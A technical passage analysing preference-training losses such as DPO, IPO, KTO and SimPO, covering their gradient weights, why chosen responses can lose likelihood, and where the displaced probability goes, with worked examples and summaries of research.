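−βf′(0) − β²f″(0)h

For DPO with β = 0.1, this line starts at 0.05 and reaches zero at 20 nats, so DPO begins much like a rescaled IPO with a target of 20 nats. At 5 nats the line gives 0.0375, close to the true DPO weight of 0.0378. At 20 nats the line gives zero, but the true weight is still 0.012, about a quarter of its starting value.

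This also explains why the best β depends on the loss. With Tang and colleagues' scaling, the squared loss at β restrains the model about as strongly as the logistic loss at 2β, at least for small margins. They tested all six losses on a summarisation task, using a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at β around 1, and most of the others at around 10. But all six reached similar peak performance at a similar distance from the reference model. In a second evaluation, judged by the language model PaLM 2, every loss did best at β between 0.1 and 1, and the results were again close.

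On this task, the choice of β mattered more than the shape of the weight. But all six losses have d_w = d_l, so the experiment does not test the effect of giving the two responses different multipliers.

### Hinges, lengths and chosen-only terms

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted an earlier method, sequence likelihood calibration, to human preferences. As Chen and colleagues write its loss,

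L = max(0, γ − m) − λ log π(y_w|x)

In the preference part of the gradient, the hinge gives the same weight to every pair short of the required gap γ, even one that the model ranks badly wrong, and no weight to pairs beyond γ. For those pairs, only the λ term remains, which is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the same coefficients, but its formulas have an extra factor of 1/π(y|x) because it differentiates with respect to the probabilities themselves.

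Other papers use the name SLiC for different losses. The version in *Cal-DPO* (2024) is max(0, 1 − βh), the hinge loss in the table above, which has a reference model and no chosen-only term. Both coefficients are β while the margin is below 1/β and zero otherwise. Ethayarajh and colleagues write the extra term as a loss on responses sampled from a model. That version does not fit the two-term form because each sampled response adds its own score vector.

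CPO adds the same chosen-only term to a DPO-like loss without a reference model. Because λ is constant while the sigmoid shrinks during training, CPO gradually turns into supervised fine-tuning on separated pairs. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a pair with m = 0 has d_w = 0.10 and d_l = 0.05, a ratio of 2. At m = 30, d_w is 0.055 and d_l is 0.005, and the ratio is 11.5.

Without a reference model, pairs also no longer start with equal weights. Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 400, and the model gives every token a log-probability of −0.5. The log-likelihoods are −100 and −200, so m = 100, and with β = 0.1 the sigmoid part of the CPO weight is 0.0000045. If the longer response were the chosen one, it would be 0.1. Since every token has the same probability, the difference in length alone determines how much the pair contributes to the preference part of training.

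SimPO also has no reference model, but it divides each log-likelihood by the length of the response. In the same example, m_n is zero whichever response is the chosen one, so the sigmoid is σ(γ) in both cases. The coefficients are also divided by length, giving β/n_w and β/n_l times the shared sigmoid. Their ratio depends only on the two lengths, so it stays the same throughout training. For example, if the chosen response is half as long as the rejected one, d_w is twice d_l. A response's score vector is a sum over its tokens, and dividing by length turns that sum into an average, so a response does not get a larger total push merely for being long.

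R-DPO, which Chen and colleagues also analyse, corrects for length differently, by adding α(n_w − n_l) to the argument of DPO's sigmoid. Both terms then have the weight βσ(−βh − α(n_w − n_l)). A positive α lowers the weight of pairs whose chosen response is longer, but d_w and d_l remain equal.

### Separate weights for each response

In all the losses so far, both coefficients depend on a comparison between the two responses. In DIL-BCE, d_w depends only on how the chosen response's likelihood has changed, and d_l only on how the rejected response's likelihood has changed.

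In the earlier example, the chosen response lost 2 nats and the rejected one lost 12, and DPO's weight on both terms fell by almost half. Under DIL-BCE, both coefficients start at 0.5. After the same changes, d_w rises to 0.88 because the chosen response has become less likely, and d_l falls to 0.000006. The push-up term therefore gets stronger when the chosen response loses likelihood, even if the margin is growing.

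KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) also treats the responses separately, and it does not need pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed it for data in which each response has a label of desirable or undesirable, and they apply it to preference data by counting every chosen response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable. Their loss for a desirable response is

λ_D − λ_D σ(β(Δ_w − z_0))

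and for an undesirable one

λ_U − λ_U σ(β(z_0 − Δ_l))

Differentiating these gives the coefficients in the table. The reference point z_0 is an estimate of how far the model has moved overall from the reference model. To compute it, the training program pairs prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. Although z_0 depends on the model, the program holds it constant during differentiation, so the step still has two terms.

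Chen and colleagues simplify the loss by dropping both β and z_0, which leaves λ_w σ′(−Δ_w) and λ_l σ′(Δ_l). These weights still peak in the middle and vanish at both ends, but the peak is far too narrow. With β = 0.1 and z_0 = 0, a chosen response that has lost 10 nats keeps 79% of its starting weight in the original loss, compared with 0.02% in the simplified version.

The weight on a response is largest when its gain in nats equals the reference point z_0. If z_0 = 10, a chosen response with no gain has 79% of the maximum weight. A rejected response that has lost 10 nats is 20 nats from the peak, so it has 42% of the maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that z_0 is never negative, so weights on rejected responses shrink sooner.

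The constants λ_D and λ_U set the balance between desirable and undesirable responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the ratio of λ_D n_D to λ_U n_U is between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one and λ_U = 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15.

Under KTO, a response that has moved very far in the wrong direction has almost no influence on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled data, but acknowledge that it can also make the model miss hard but important examples. They tested the choice by training a 7-billion-parameter model with several versions of the loss. Replacing the sigmoid with its logarithm gave the coefficients the same shape as in DIL-BCE, so they stayed large for responses that had moved the wrong way. Accuracy fell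 by 11.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Removing z_0 lowered accuracy by 4.0 and 3.6 points, respectively. With constant weights, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. These results come from one model and one preference dataset, UltraFeedback, but the differences are much larger than those Tang and colleagues found among losses with a shared weight.

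## Why can the chosen response become less likely?

DPO and IPO give the push-up and push-down terms equal weight, yet the chosen response often ends training less likely than it started. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, trained on 100 pairs of Anthropic's dialogues for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). The average log-likelihoods, in nats, were:

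| Responses | Epoch 1 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −247.2 | −280.5 | −308.3 |
| Rejected | −258.9 | −334.5 | −436.9 |
| Growth of the margin since epoch 1 | 0 | 42.3 | 116.9 |

The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 nats and that of the rejected ones by 178, so the margin still grew by 117. Chosen responses often become less likely under DPO, but a fall this large is unusual because developers usually train for about one epoch.

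The DPO loss allows the chosen response to become less likely because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a toy case in which the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a is the probability of the chosen response and b that of the rejected one. Setting b = 0 minimises this loss for any positive a, so the chosen response could end up with a probability of 0.9 or 0.001. But the example doesn't explain why gradient descent would take the model to the lower value.

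### One step on one pair

A small change Δθ in the parameters changes a response's log-likelihood by about ⟨s, Δθ⟩, the inner product of its score vector with that change (multiply matching entries and add up the results). With c for the pair weight, the DPO step is Δθ = ηc(s_w − s_l), so

Δ log π(y_w|x) ≈ ηc(‖s_w‖² − ⟨s_w, s_l⟩)

Δ log π(y_l|x) ≈ ηc(⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_l‖²)

Yuan and colleagues derive these expressions and call each likelihood's dependence on the other response's gradient "gradient entanglement". In the chosen response's expression, ‖s_w‖² comes from the push-up term and −⟨s_w, s_l⟩ from the push-down term. If the two score vectors point in similar directions, a step that lowers the rejected response's likelihood also lowers the chosen one's.

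The inner product tends to be positive. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which uses the same expansion, attributes this to the prompt and vocabulary representations that the two responses share. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine between the score vectors during training and also found it typically positive.

Three outcomes are possible. The changes in this table are in units of ηc:

| Inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ | Example: ‖s_w‖², ‖s_l‖², inner product | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
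|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | 4, 9, 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| Between ‖s_w‖² and a larger ‖s_l‖² | 4, 9, 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Between ‖s_l‖² and a larger ‖s_w‖² | 9, 4, 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

As derived earlier, the margin grows by ηc‖s_w − s_l‖², so the loss on the pair falls whether the two likelihoods separate, fall together or rise together. The chosen response can't become less likely while the rejected one becomes more likely. That would require the inner product of s_w and s_l to exceed both ‖s_w‖² and ‖s_l‖², but it is at most ‖s_w‖‖s_l‖, which lies between them.

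The chosen response can become less likely only if the rejected response has the longer score vector, however similar the two vectors' directions are. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, the chosen response loses likelihood only when ρ‖s_l‖ > ‖s_w‖, and ρ is at most 1. When the lengths are equal, the chosen response still becomes more likely, but slowly, even at ρ = 0.99. In the example with −1 and −4, the lengths are 2 and 3 and ρ is 0.83, so ρ‖s_l‖ is 2.5, which exceeds 2.

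A rejected response can have the longer score vector because it has more tokens or because its tokens are less likely, which makes the entries 1 − p larger. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses tends to widen the difference in length, since it makes their tokens more likely and so shortens s_w. Preference training can widen it further by making the rejected tokens less likely. The probability of a chosen response may therefore rise early in preference training and fall later.

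Yuan and colleagues trained models with several margin-based losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. The chosen and rejected log-likelihoods often rose or fell together while the margin between them widened. The expansion also applies to IPO, with IPO's weight in place of c. When the margin exceeds IPO's target, the weight is negative and every sign flips, so in the same example the chosen response would gain 1 unit for every 4 that the rejected one gains.

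### How shared tokens enlarge the inner product

Yuan and colleagues prove that tokens common to both responses can enlarge the inner product of the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities. In the simplest case, training changes only the model's last layer, the matrix that turns the internal vector at each position into logits. The gradient of one token's log-probability is then the outer product of the logit gradient e_y − p and that internal vector. The inner product of two such gradients is the inner product of their internal vectors times the inner product of their logit gradients.

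Take internal vectors of length 1, and start with the position where the responses first differ. The context is the same in both, so the step on the logits is e_w − e_l, as derived earlier. If the model gives the chosen token probability p_w and the rejected token p_l, their log-probabilities change, in units of ηc, by

chosen: 1 − p_w + p_l

rejected: −(1 + p_w − p_l)

When each response is a single token, a small DPO step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

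Now suppose the same word follows both openings. Its logit gradients in the two contexts have an inner product of at least (1 − p)(1 − p′), where p and p′ are its probabilities after the chosen and the rejected opening. This bound is never negative, so the shared word adds to ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ if the internal vectors are similar.

A shared word can also make both responses less likely. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, the shared word has probability 0.6 after the chosen opening and 0.2 after the rejected one, and the internal vectors have a cosine of 0.9. The word adds 0.32 to ‖s_w‖², 1.28 to ‖s_l‖² and 0.58 to the inner product. It therefore contributes −0.26 to the chosen response's change and −0.70 to the rejected response's change. The push-up term raises the word's logit by 0.4 in the chosen context, and the push-down term lowers it by 0.8 in the rejected context. Because the contexts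 are so similar, each push also affects the other context, and the larger downward push lowers the logit in both.

If the tokens at the first difference had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they would contribute 0.8 towards raising the chosen response's likelihood. Four shared words like the one above would outweigh that, leaving aside interactions between different positions. Near-certain words matter much less. For example, a full stop with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 would add only about 0.01 to the inner product.

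Text before the first difference has the same gradient in both responses, so it adds the same amount to ‖s_w‖², ‖s_l‖² and ⟨s_w, s_l⟩. This raises the cosine, but the amounts cancel in both formulas, again ignoring interactions between positions. A high cosine alone is therefore weak evidence that the chosen response will become less likely.

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of shared tokens on a sentiment task, where the answer was either a single word or that word followed by a fixed suffix. With single words, the chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as the formula predicts. With the suffix, both answers became less likely. But they acknowledge that the inner product did not exceed ‖s_w‖² in the suffix tests, so the condition for a single pair doesn't explain why the chosen answer became less likely.

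One possible explanation is that training averages over many pairs, while the formula covers only one. If every answer ends in the same suffix, the terms that push down other pairs' rejected responses also act on that suffix. The formula also assumes small steps of plain gradient descent, but most developers use optimisers that rescale each parameter's gradient.

### Which ratio of weights separates the two responses?

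For losses with separate incentive coefficients, the same calculation gives

Δ log π(y_w|x) ≈ η(d_w‖s_w‖² − d_l⟨s_w, s_l⟩)

Δ log π(y_l|x) ≈ η(d_w⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − d_l‖s_l‖²)

Suppose both coefficients and the inner product are positive. The chosen response then rises if d_w/d_l is above ⟨s_w, s_l⟩/‖s_w‖², and the rejected one falls if d_w/d_l is below ‖s_l‖²/⟨s_w, s_l⟩. Chen and colleagues call the range between these two limits the disentanglement band. With squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, it runs from 5/4 = 1.25 to 9/5 = 1.8. Here are the changes at several ratios, in units of ηd_l:

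| d_w/d_l | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | −6.5 | +3.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

At 1.5 the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls. At 2 both rise. At 5 the rejected response rises more than the chosen one, so the margin shrinks. A step of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response alone also shrinks the margin on this pair, raising the chosen response by 4 units and the rejected one by 5.

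The band's upper limit is 1/ρ² times its lower limit, here 1.44 times, so the band narrows as the score vectors become more alike. Its centre on a logarithmic scale is ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, which is 3/2 in the example. Chen and colleagues recommend this value because it leaves the most room for random variation in either direction. DPO and IPO always have a ratio of 1. That is ideal when the two score vectors are equally long, but it may lie outside the band when their lengths differ.

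In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-2.8B, DPO and IPO often lowered the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses. CPO adds a constant to d_w, and its ratio often reached or exceeded the band's upper edge, so both likelihoods tended to rise. This happened even though the score vectors were less alike under CPO, which made the band wider.

DIL-BCE stayed inside the band more reliably, and its coefficients may explain this. Both d_w and d_l start at 0.5, and in the worked example their ratio of 1 lowers both likelihoods. Once the log-likelihood of the chosen response has fallen by 0.1 nats and that of the rejected one by 0.4, d_w has risen to 0.525 and d_l has fallen to 0.401. Their ratio is then 1.31, which is inside the band if the score vectors have not changed much.

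Separate coefficients don't guarantee this, however. DDRO (direct density ratio optimization), another loss that treats the two responses separately, also left the band on Pythia-2.8B. The score vectors change at every step, and the band moves with them, so Chen and colleagues use their equations to find which way the likelihoods tend to move, not to predict exact trajectories.

### Does a small probability make the push-down term larger?

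Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, explain the weak rise of chosen responses without score vectors. They treat the loss as a function of two probability ratios, x_1 = π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) and x_2 = π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x), and differentiate with respect to each:

∂L/∂x_1 = −βσ(−βh)/x_1

∂L/∂x_2 = βσ(−βh)/x_2

The derivative for the rejected response is larger by the factor x_1/x_2, which equals exp(h). This factor is 1 at the start of training and about 22,000 when the margin h is 10 nats. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the chosen one's, but they report no experiments.

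*3D-Properties* differentiates with respect to the probabilities and gets the factor π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x), which need not be 1 at the start. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit (for β below 1) and the chosen response's derivative approaches zero. DPO then supposedly only suppresses rejected responses. In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to the gradient with respect to the parameters. They write the push-down term as ∇π(y_l|x)/π(y_l|x) and infer that a tiny denominator makes the update extremely large.

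The derivatives are correct, but they don't describe the training step. Training can't set the probability of a response directly. It changes parameters, and the probability responds according to

∇_θ π(y|x) = π(y|x) · s

A response with a thousandth of the probability has a derivative a thousand times larger, but its probability is also a thousand times less sensitive to the parameters, for a score vector of the same length. In the chain rule the two factors multiply to 1:

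(∂L/∂π(y_l|x)) · ∇_θ π(y_l|x) = [βσ(−βh)/π(y_l|x)] · π(y_l|x) s_l = βσ(−βh) s_l

That is the push-down term derived earlier, and it has the same pair weight as the push-up term. The numerator in Xiao and colleagues' expression shrinks along with the denominator, so the fraction equals the score vector s_l.

The factor can be misleading, as the earlier toy vocabulary shows. Suppose the chosen token A has probability 0.70 and the rejected token D has probability 0.02, so the factor is 35. In units of ηc, a DPO step on the logits raises log p(A) by 0.32 and lowers log p(D) by 1.68, a ratio of about 5. In the same units, p(A) rises by 0.22 and p(D) falls by 0.034, so the chosen token's probability changes more than six times as much.

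At the position where the responses first differ, the chosen token's log-probability rises by 1 − (p_w − p_l) and the rejected token's falls by 1 + (p_w − p_l). These always add up to 2. As the chosen token nears certainty, its rise approaches zero and the rejected token's fall approaches 2. The push-up term therefore fades, while the push-down term keeps its strength until the margin reduces the pair weight. The softmax makes s_l longer than s_w in this way, but the logit gradient stays finite.

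*3D-Properties* supports its argument with a small neural network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. The likelihood of the chosen responses first rose and then fell, while the derivative with respect to the rejected responses' probabilities rose sharply. Any loss of this kind would show that sharp rise, because the derivative contains 1/π(y_l|x). The fall in likelihood is a real effect of training, but it doesn't require an exploding gradient. The network shares its parameters across the four prompts, so a step on one pair can make another pair's chosen response less likely.

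The same researchers also trained Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, using solutions from the model itself or from other sources. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that earned the top score rose from 32.2% to 37.1% when the model wrote both the chosen and the rejected solution, and fell to 26.8% when it wrote neither. They attribute the difference to the likelihood of rejected responses falling more slowly when the model wrote them. But the lengths of the score vectors would also imply a slower decline, since a model's own text contains fewer tokens to which it assigns low probability. The difference was also much smaller for the 33-billion-parameter model, whose share rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own solutions and to 46.6% with outside ones.

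### Does fine-tuning on the chosen responses make a fall inevitable?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the likelihood of chosen responses should fall when training follows the usual recipe. Their argument starts from an identity. Draw responses from the reference model and average their log-ratios:

E_{y∼π_ref}[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. So any training that changes the model's distribution lowers the average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference model.

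Individual responses can still become more likely. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The log-probability of the most likely response rises by 0.34 nats, but the average log-ratio, weighted by the reference probabilities, is −0.09.

Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses alone. If fine-tuning reproduces the distribution of chosen responses exactly, an average over chosen responses is the same as an average over the reference model's responses. The identity then applies to the chosen responses, so their average log-ratio must fall as soon as the model moves away from the reference.

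Fine-tuning never achieves an exact match, and the size of the mismatch matters. If P is the actual distribution of chosen responses, a little algebra gives

E_{y∼P}[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = KL(P ‖ π_ref) − KL(P ‖ π)

The average log-probability of the chosen responses can therefore rise by at most KL(P ‖ π_ref), which measures how far the fine-tuned reference model π_ref still is from their distribution P. This limit is higher after a short fine-tuning run than after a thorough one.

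The log-likelihood has much more room to rise for responses in the training set. If the dataset has one chosen response for a prompt, P puts all its probability on that response, and KL(P ‖ π_ref) is minus its log-likelihood under the reference model. For the 200-token response from the first section, that is 71 nats. The identity allows a model to memorise the chosen responses and make every one of them more likely, so the prediction of a fall applies to fresh responses from the same source.

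The conclusion also changes if the fine-tuned model wrote both responses in every pair. The average log-probability over chosen and rejected responses then has to fall, but the average for chosen responses can still rise if the average for rejected ones falls by more.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with and without prior fine-tuning, using Pythia-2.8B and the Reddit summaries. After fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both responses declined while the margin between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the average implicit reward had little discernible trend, and that of the chosen responses stayed above zero. These results fit their argument, but they also fit gradient entanglement, because fine-tuning on the chosen responses shortens s_w.

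*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) overstates the argument by treating it as proof that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. Rafailov and colleagues note that the identity alone requires only an average decline. Their conclusion about chosen responses also depends on the fine-tuning step. The identity compares only the reference model with the trained one, so it doesn't show which gradient steps cause the decline.

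### When a falling likelihood does harm

A drop in the chosen response's likelihood isn't necessarily harmful. A model has almost no chance of writing a given 200-token response word for word, so users lose nothing if its log-probability falls by 10 nats because the model now prefers a good paraphrase. If the chosen response is mediocre, a better model should give it less probability. Chen and colleagues treat preserving the chosen response as a natural goal after supervised fine-tuning, but call it "not universally optimal".

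The fall matters more when the model should reproduce the chosen response. Yuan and colleagues point to cases where the preferred responses are already ideal. If the correct answer is a single token with probability 0.9, a fall of 10 nats in its log-probability leaves it with a probability of about 0.00004, and the answer has no paraphrases that could gain the lost probability.

Mathematical solutions lie in between, because a correct one can be written in many ways but a single wrong step can ruin it. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that reasoning got worse when models were trained with DPO and SimPO on pairs whose chosen solution was the shorter one, and attributes this to gradient entanglement. This explanation is plausible for DPO, since a longer rejected solution tends to have a score vector with a larger norm. SimPO counteracts this by dividing each log-likelihood by the response's length,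 so length alone is a weaker explanation for SimPO.

Entanglement can also do harm when both responses become more likely. If the rejected one is unsafe, training raises the probability of an unsafe answer while the loss falls, which Yuan and colleagues warn is a safety failure. A developer who watches only the loss or the margin would miss it, so the two log-likelihoods need to be tracked separately.

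## Where does the probability removed from the rejected response go?

If training makes both responses in a pair less likely, other responses must become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. The loss has no term for these other responses, so it doesn't control which of them gain probability.

The responses that gain probability get hardly any of it from the rejected response itself, because a long response has so little probability to begin with that removing all of it would free almost nothing. The large shifts happen in the next-token distributions, where a single token can hold much of the probability.

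### One position, four tokens

Suppose the model is choosing among four tokens. The most likely token, which appears in neither response, has probability 0.60, the chosen token 0.25, the rejected token 0.10 and another token 0.05. A push-down step of size 1 on the logits lowers the rejected token's logit by 0.90 and raises every other logit by that token's own probability. When this step is paired with an equal push up on the chosen token, the probability terms cancel, as derived earlier, so the chosen token's logit rises by 1, the rejected token's falls by 1 and the other two don't change.

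| Token | Before | After the push-down step alone | After the paired step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Chosen | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Rejected | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The push-down step alone lowers the rejected token's probability by about 0.07 but raises the most likely token's probability by about 0.13. The difference comes from the chosen token and the remaining token, which also lose probability.

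A short calculation gives the rule. For a small push-down step, the log-probability of any token i except the rejected one changes, per unit of step size, by

p_i − (Σ_j p_j² − p_l)

where p_l is the rejected token's probability. A token gains only if its probability is above the threshold in brackets. Here the threshold is 0.435 − 0.10 = 0.335, and only the favourite is above it.

The paired step can't lower the chosen token's probability, however large the step is. A step of size a multiplies the chosen token's exp(z) by e^a and doesn't increase any other token's exp(z), so the softmax denominator grows by at most the same factor.

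If training could set each logit freely, and if the chosen and rejected tokens followed the same context, neither DPO nor IPO (below its target margin) could make the chosen token less likely. Neither condition holds in real models, because their logits depend on shared parameters and the contexts differ after the first token where the two responses diverge. After that token, the gradient term lowering the rejected response acts on distributions that the term raising the chosen response doesn't directly correct.

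### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call the flow of probability towards already likely outputs the squeezing effect. They prove it for a softmax classifier that trains only its last layer, on fixed features. The proof covers a single training step that pushes one label down and has no term that pushes another label up. In that step, the rejected label always loses probability, and the most likely of the other labels always gains.

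Which of the remaining labels gain probability depends on the distribution, and the threshold above reproduces the cases the paper describes. If all labels are equally likely, the threshold is zero and every other label gains. If one label holds nearly all the probability, the threshold is close to one and only that label gains. The threshold is also higher when the rejected label is less likely, so more of the other labels lose probability.

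Pushing down unlikely text distorts the rest of the distribution most. A token with probability 10^−5 has almost no probability to remove, but the step still gives the largest logit increases to the most likely tokens, which sharpens the whole distribution. Ren and Sutherland simulated this with 50 classes. When they pushed down the most likely class, its probability went to the next most likely ones and the rest hardly changed. When they pushed down a class with a probability of roughly 10^−5, the most likely class gained a lot and all the others fell, including some that had been fairly likely.

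It also suggests that responses the model wrote itself should be safer to push down. If the model samples the rejected token, that token's expected probability equals Σ_j p_j², so the threshold averages zero. Tokens in responses from people or other models often have much lower probabilities than that.

To test the idea on language models, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of each, answers to other prompts and random strings of words. All of these became less likely during DPO. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more slowly than that of their rephrasings, which fits a gradient term that directly raises the chosen responses.

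They then looked at the most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight epochs, so the next-token distributions had become far more peaked. This is weaker evidence about which responses gained probability, because each of these tokens follows the text of the chosen response, and together they need not form a response that the model would write. The most likely token is also picked again at each measurement, so it may not be the one the model favoured before training.

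Ren and Sutherland give better support with an intervention. They first fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The summed log-probability of the most likely tokens dropped at the start of DPO, and the other tracked responses lost likelihood more slowly than in the ordinary procedure.

The proof still omits the push-up term. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this term cancels the squeezing when the two contexts are identical, and argue that squeezing dominates when they are dissimilar. They leave intermediate cases to future work.

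### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied training on a single prompt with single-token responses, a case where squeezing should not harm the chosen response. They define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses from the start to the end of training, while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

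Their prompts asked a model whether it would make a given statement. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on one-word answers, they ran 100 DPO steps on a single prompt, and did this for ten prompts in each setting. They discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, and the token whose probability rose most between the start and step 100. Both changes are averaged over runs.

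| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Largest gain by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" after a space, +0.60 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, +0.44 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes", +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No", +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" after a space, +0.69 |
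| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure", +0.86 |

(A word with a space in front of it is a separate token in these vocabularies.)

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained the most after five steps, by 0.40 on average, even though both answers in the training pair were negative. By step 25, the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a space in front, which is another spelling of the preferred answer.

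The falls in the table also overstate the lasting drop in probability. In four of the six settings, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than before training, including OLMo-1B's "Yes", which had gained 0.18. The definition compares the start and end of training, so those runs don't count as displacement on average. The temporary falls could still matter, since ordinary training takes few steps on any one prompt and may stop before the probability recovers.

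In these experiments, the falls occurred with one preference pair, with one-token answers and in a model with 8 billion parameters, so they don't require a large dataset, long responses or a small model. They don't require prior fine-tuning either, since the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10 in Llama-3-8B without it. Probabilities also fell with IPO in some settings. In OLMo-1B, for example, the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01.

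### Why a third token can gain

The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden state. Each token z in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, W_z, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of W_z and h. A DPO step with pair weight c changes both kinds of vector:

- The change in the unembeddings raises the chosen token's logit by ηc‖h‖² and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount. This is the paired step from the four-token example.
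- The change in the hidden state adds ηc(W_w − W_l) to h, which moves the logit of every token z by ηc⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩.

A token that appears in neither response gains probability if its unembedding points in the same direction as the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state h is fixed, training on one pair of chosen and rejected tokens can't lower the chosen token's probability. Any fall must therefore come from changes in h.

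In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, the hidden state is (−1/3, 2), the model learns to prefer No over Never, and ηc is 0.05. The difference between the two unembeddings is (3, 2).

| Token | Unembedding | Probability before | Logit change through h | Logit change through the unembeddings | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (3, 2) | 0.11 | +0.65 | 0 | 0.21 |
| No | (−3, 2) | 0.84 | −0.25 | +0.21 | 0.78 |
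| Never | (−6, 0) | 0.04 | −0.90 | −0.21 | 0.01 |

The first coordinate is roughly a scale from disagreement to agreement. "Never" lies further towards disagreement than "No", so a step from "Never" towards "No" is also a step towards "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, but the probability goes to "Yes". With the hidden state frozen, the same step would raise the probability of "No" from 0.84 to 0.87.

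A similar subtraction happens in real models, where the vectors have thousands of dimensions. Subtracting W_l from W_w cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remainder may have little to do with the meaning of "No". Razin and colleagues split this difference into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six settings. For Gemma-2B with "No" preferred over "Never", its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the part along the unembedding.

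The theory treats each hidden state as a parameter that training can move freely. In a transformer, the same weights produce all the hidden states, so the calculation shows which way training pushes but not the exact size of the change.

Other pairs exert pressure as well. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues derive how a step on a second pair changes the chosen token's log-probability on the first prompt. If the two pairs have no tokens in common, the change is proportional to

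π(rejected token of the second pair | x) − π(chosen token of the second pair | x)

times the inner product of the two prompts' hidden states, which was positive for every pair of prompts they checked in one subset of their data. Suppose the first prompt's chosen answer is "Yes" and the second pair prefers No over Never. If the model gives "No" 0.10 and "Never" 0.01 on the first prompt, the step on the second pair lowers the log-probability of "Yes" there, even though the two pairs don't contradict each other.

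### A score for finding the harmful pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similar expression that also contains inner products between hidden states at different positions. They simplify it to the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the hidden states at all positions of the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one. The score has the same form as the inner-product condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, but uses summed hidden states in place of score vectors. It takes much less computation because it needs no gradients. The simplification sets the coefficient on each inner product to one, although the true coefficients vary and only about 69% of them were positive in the data.

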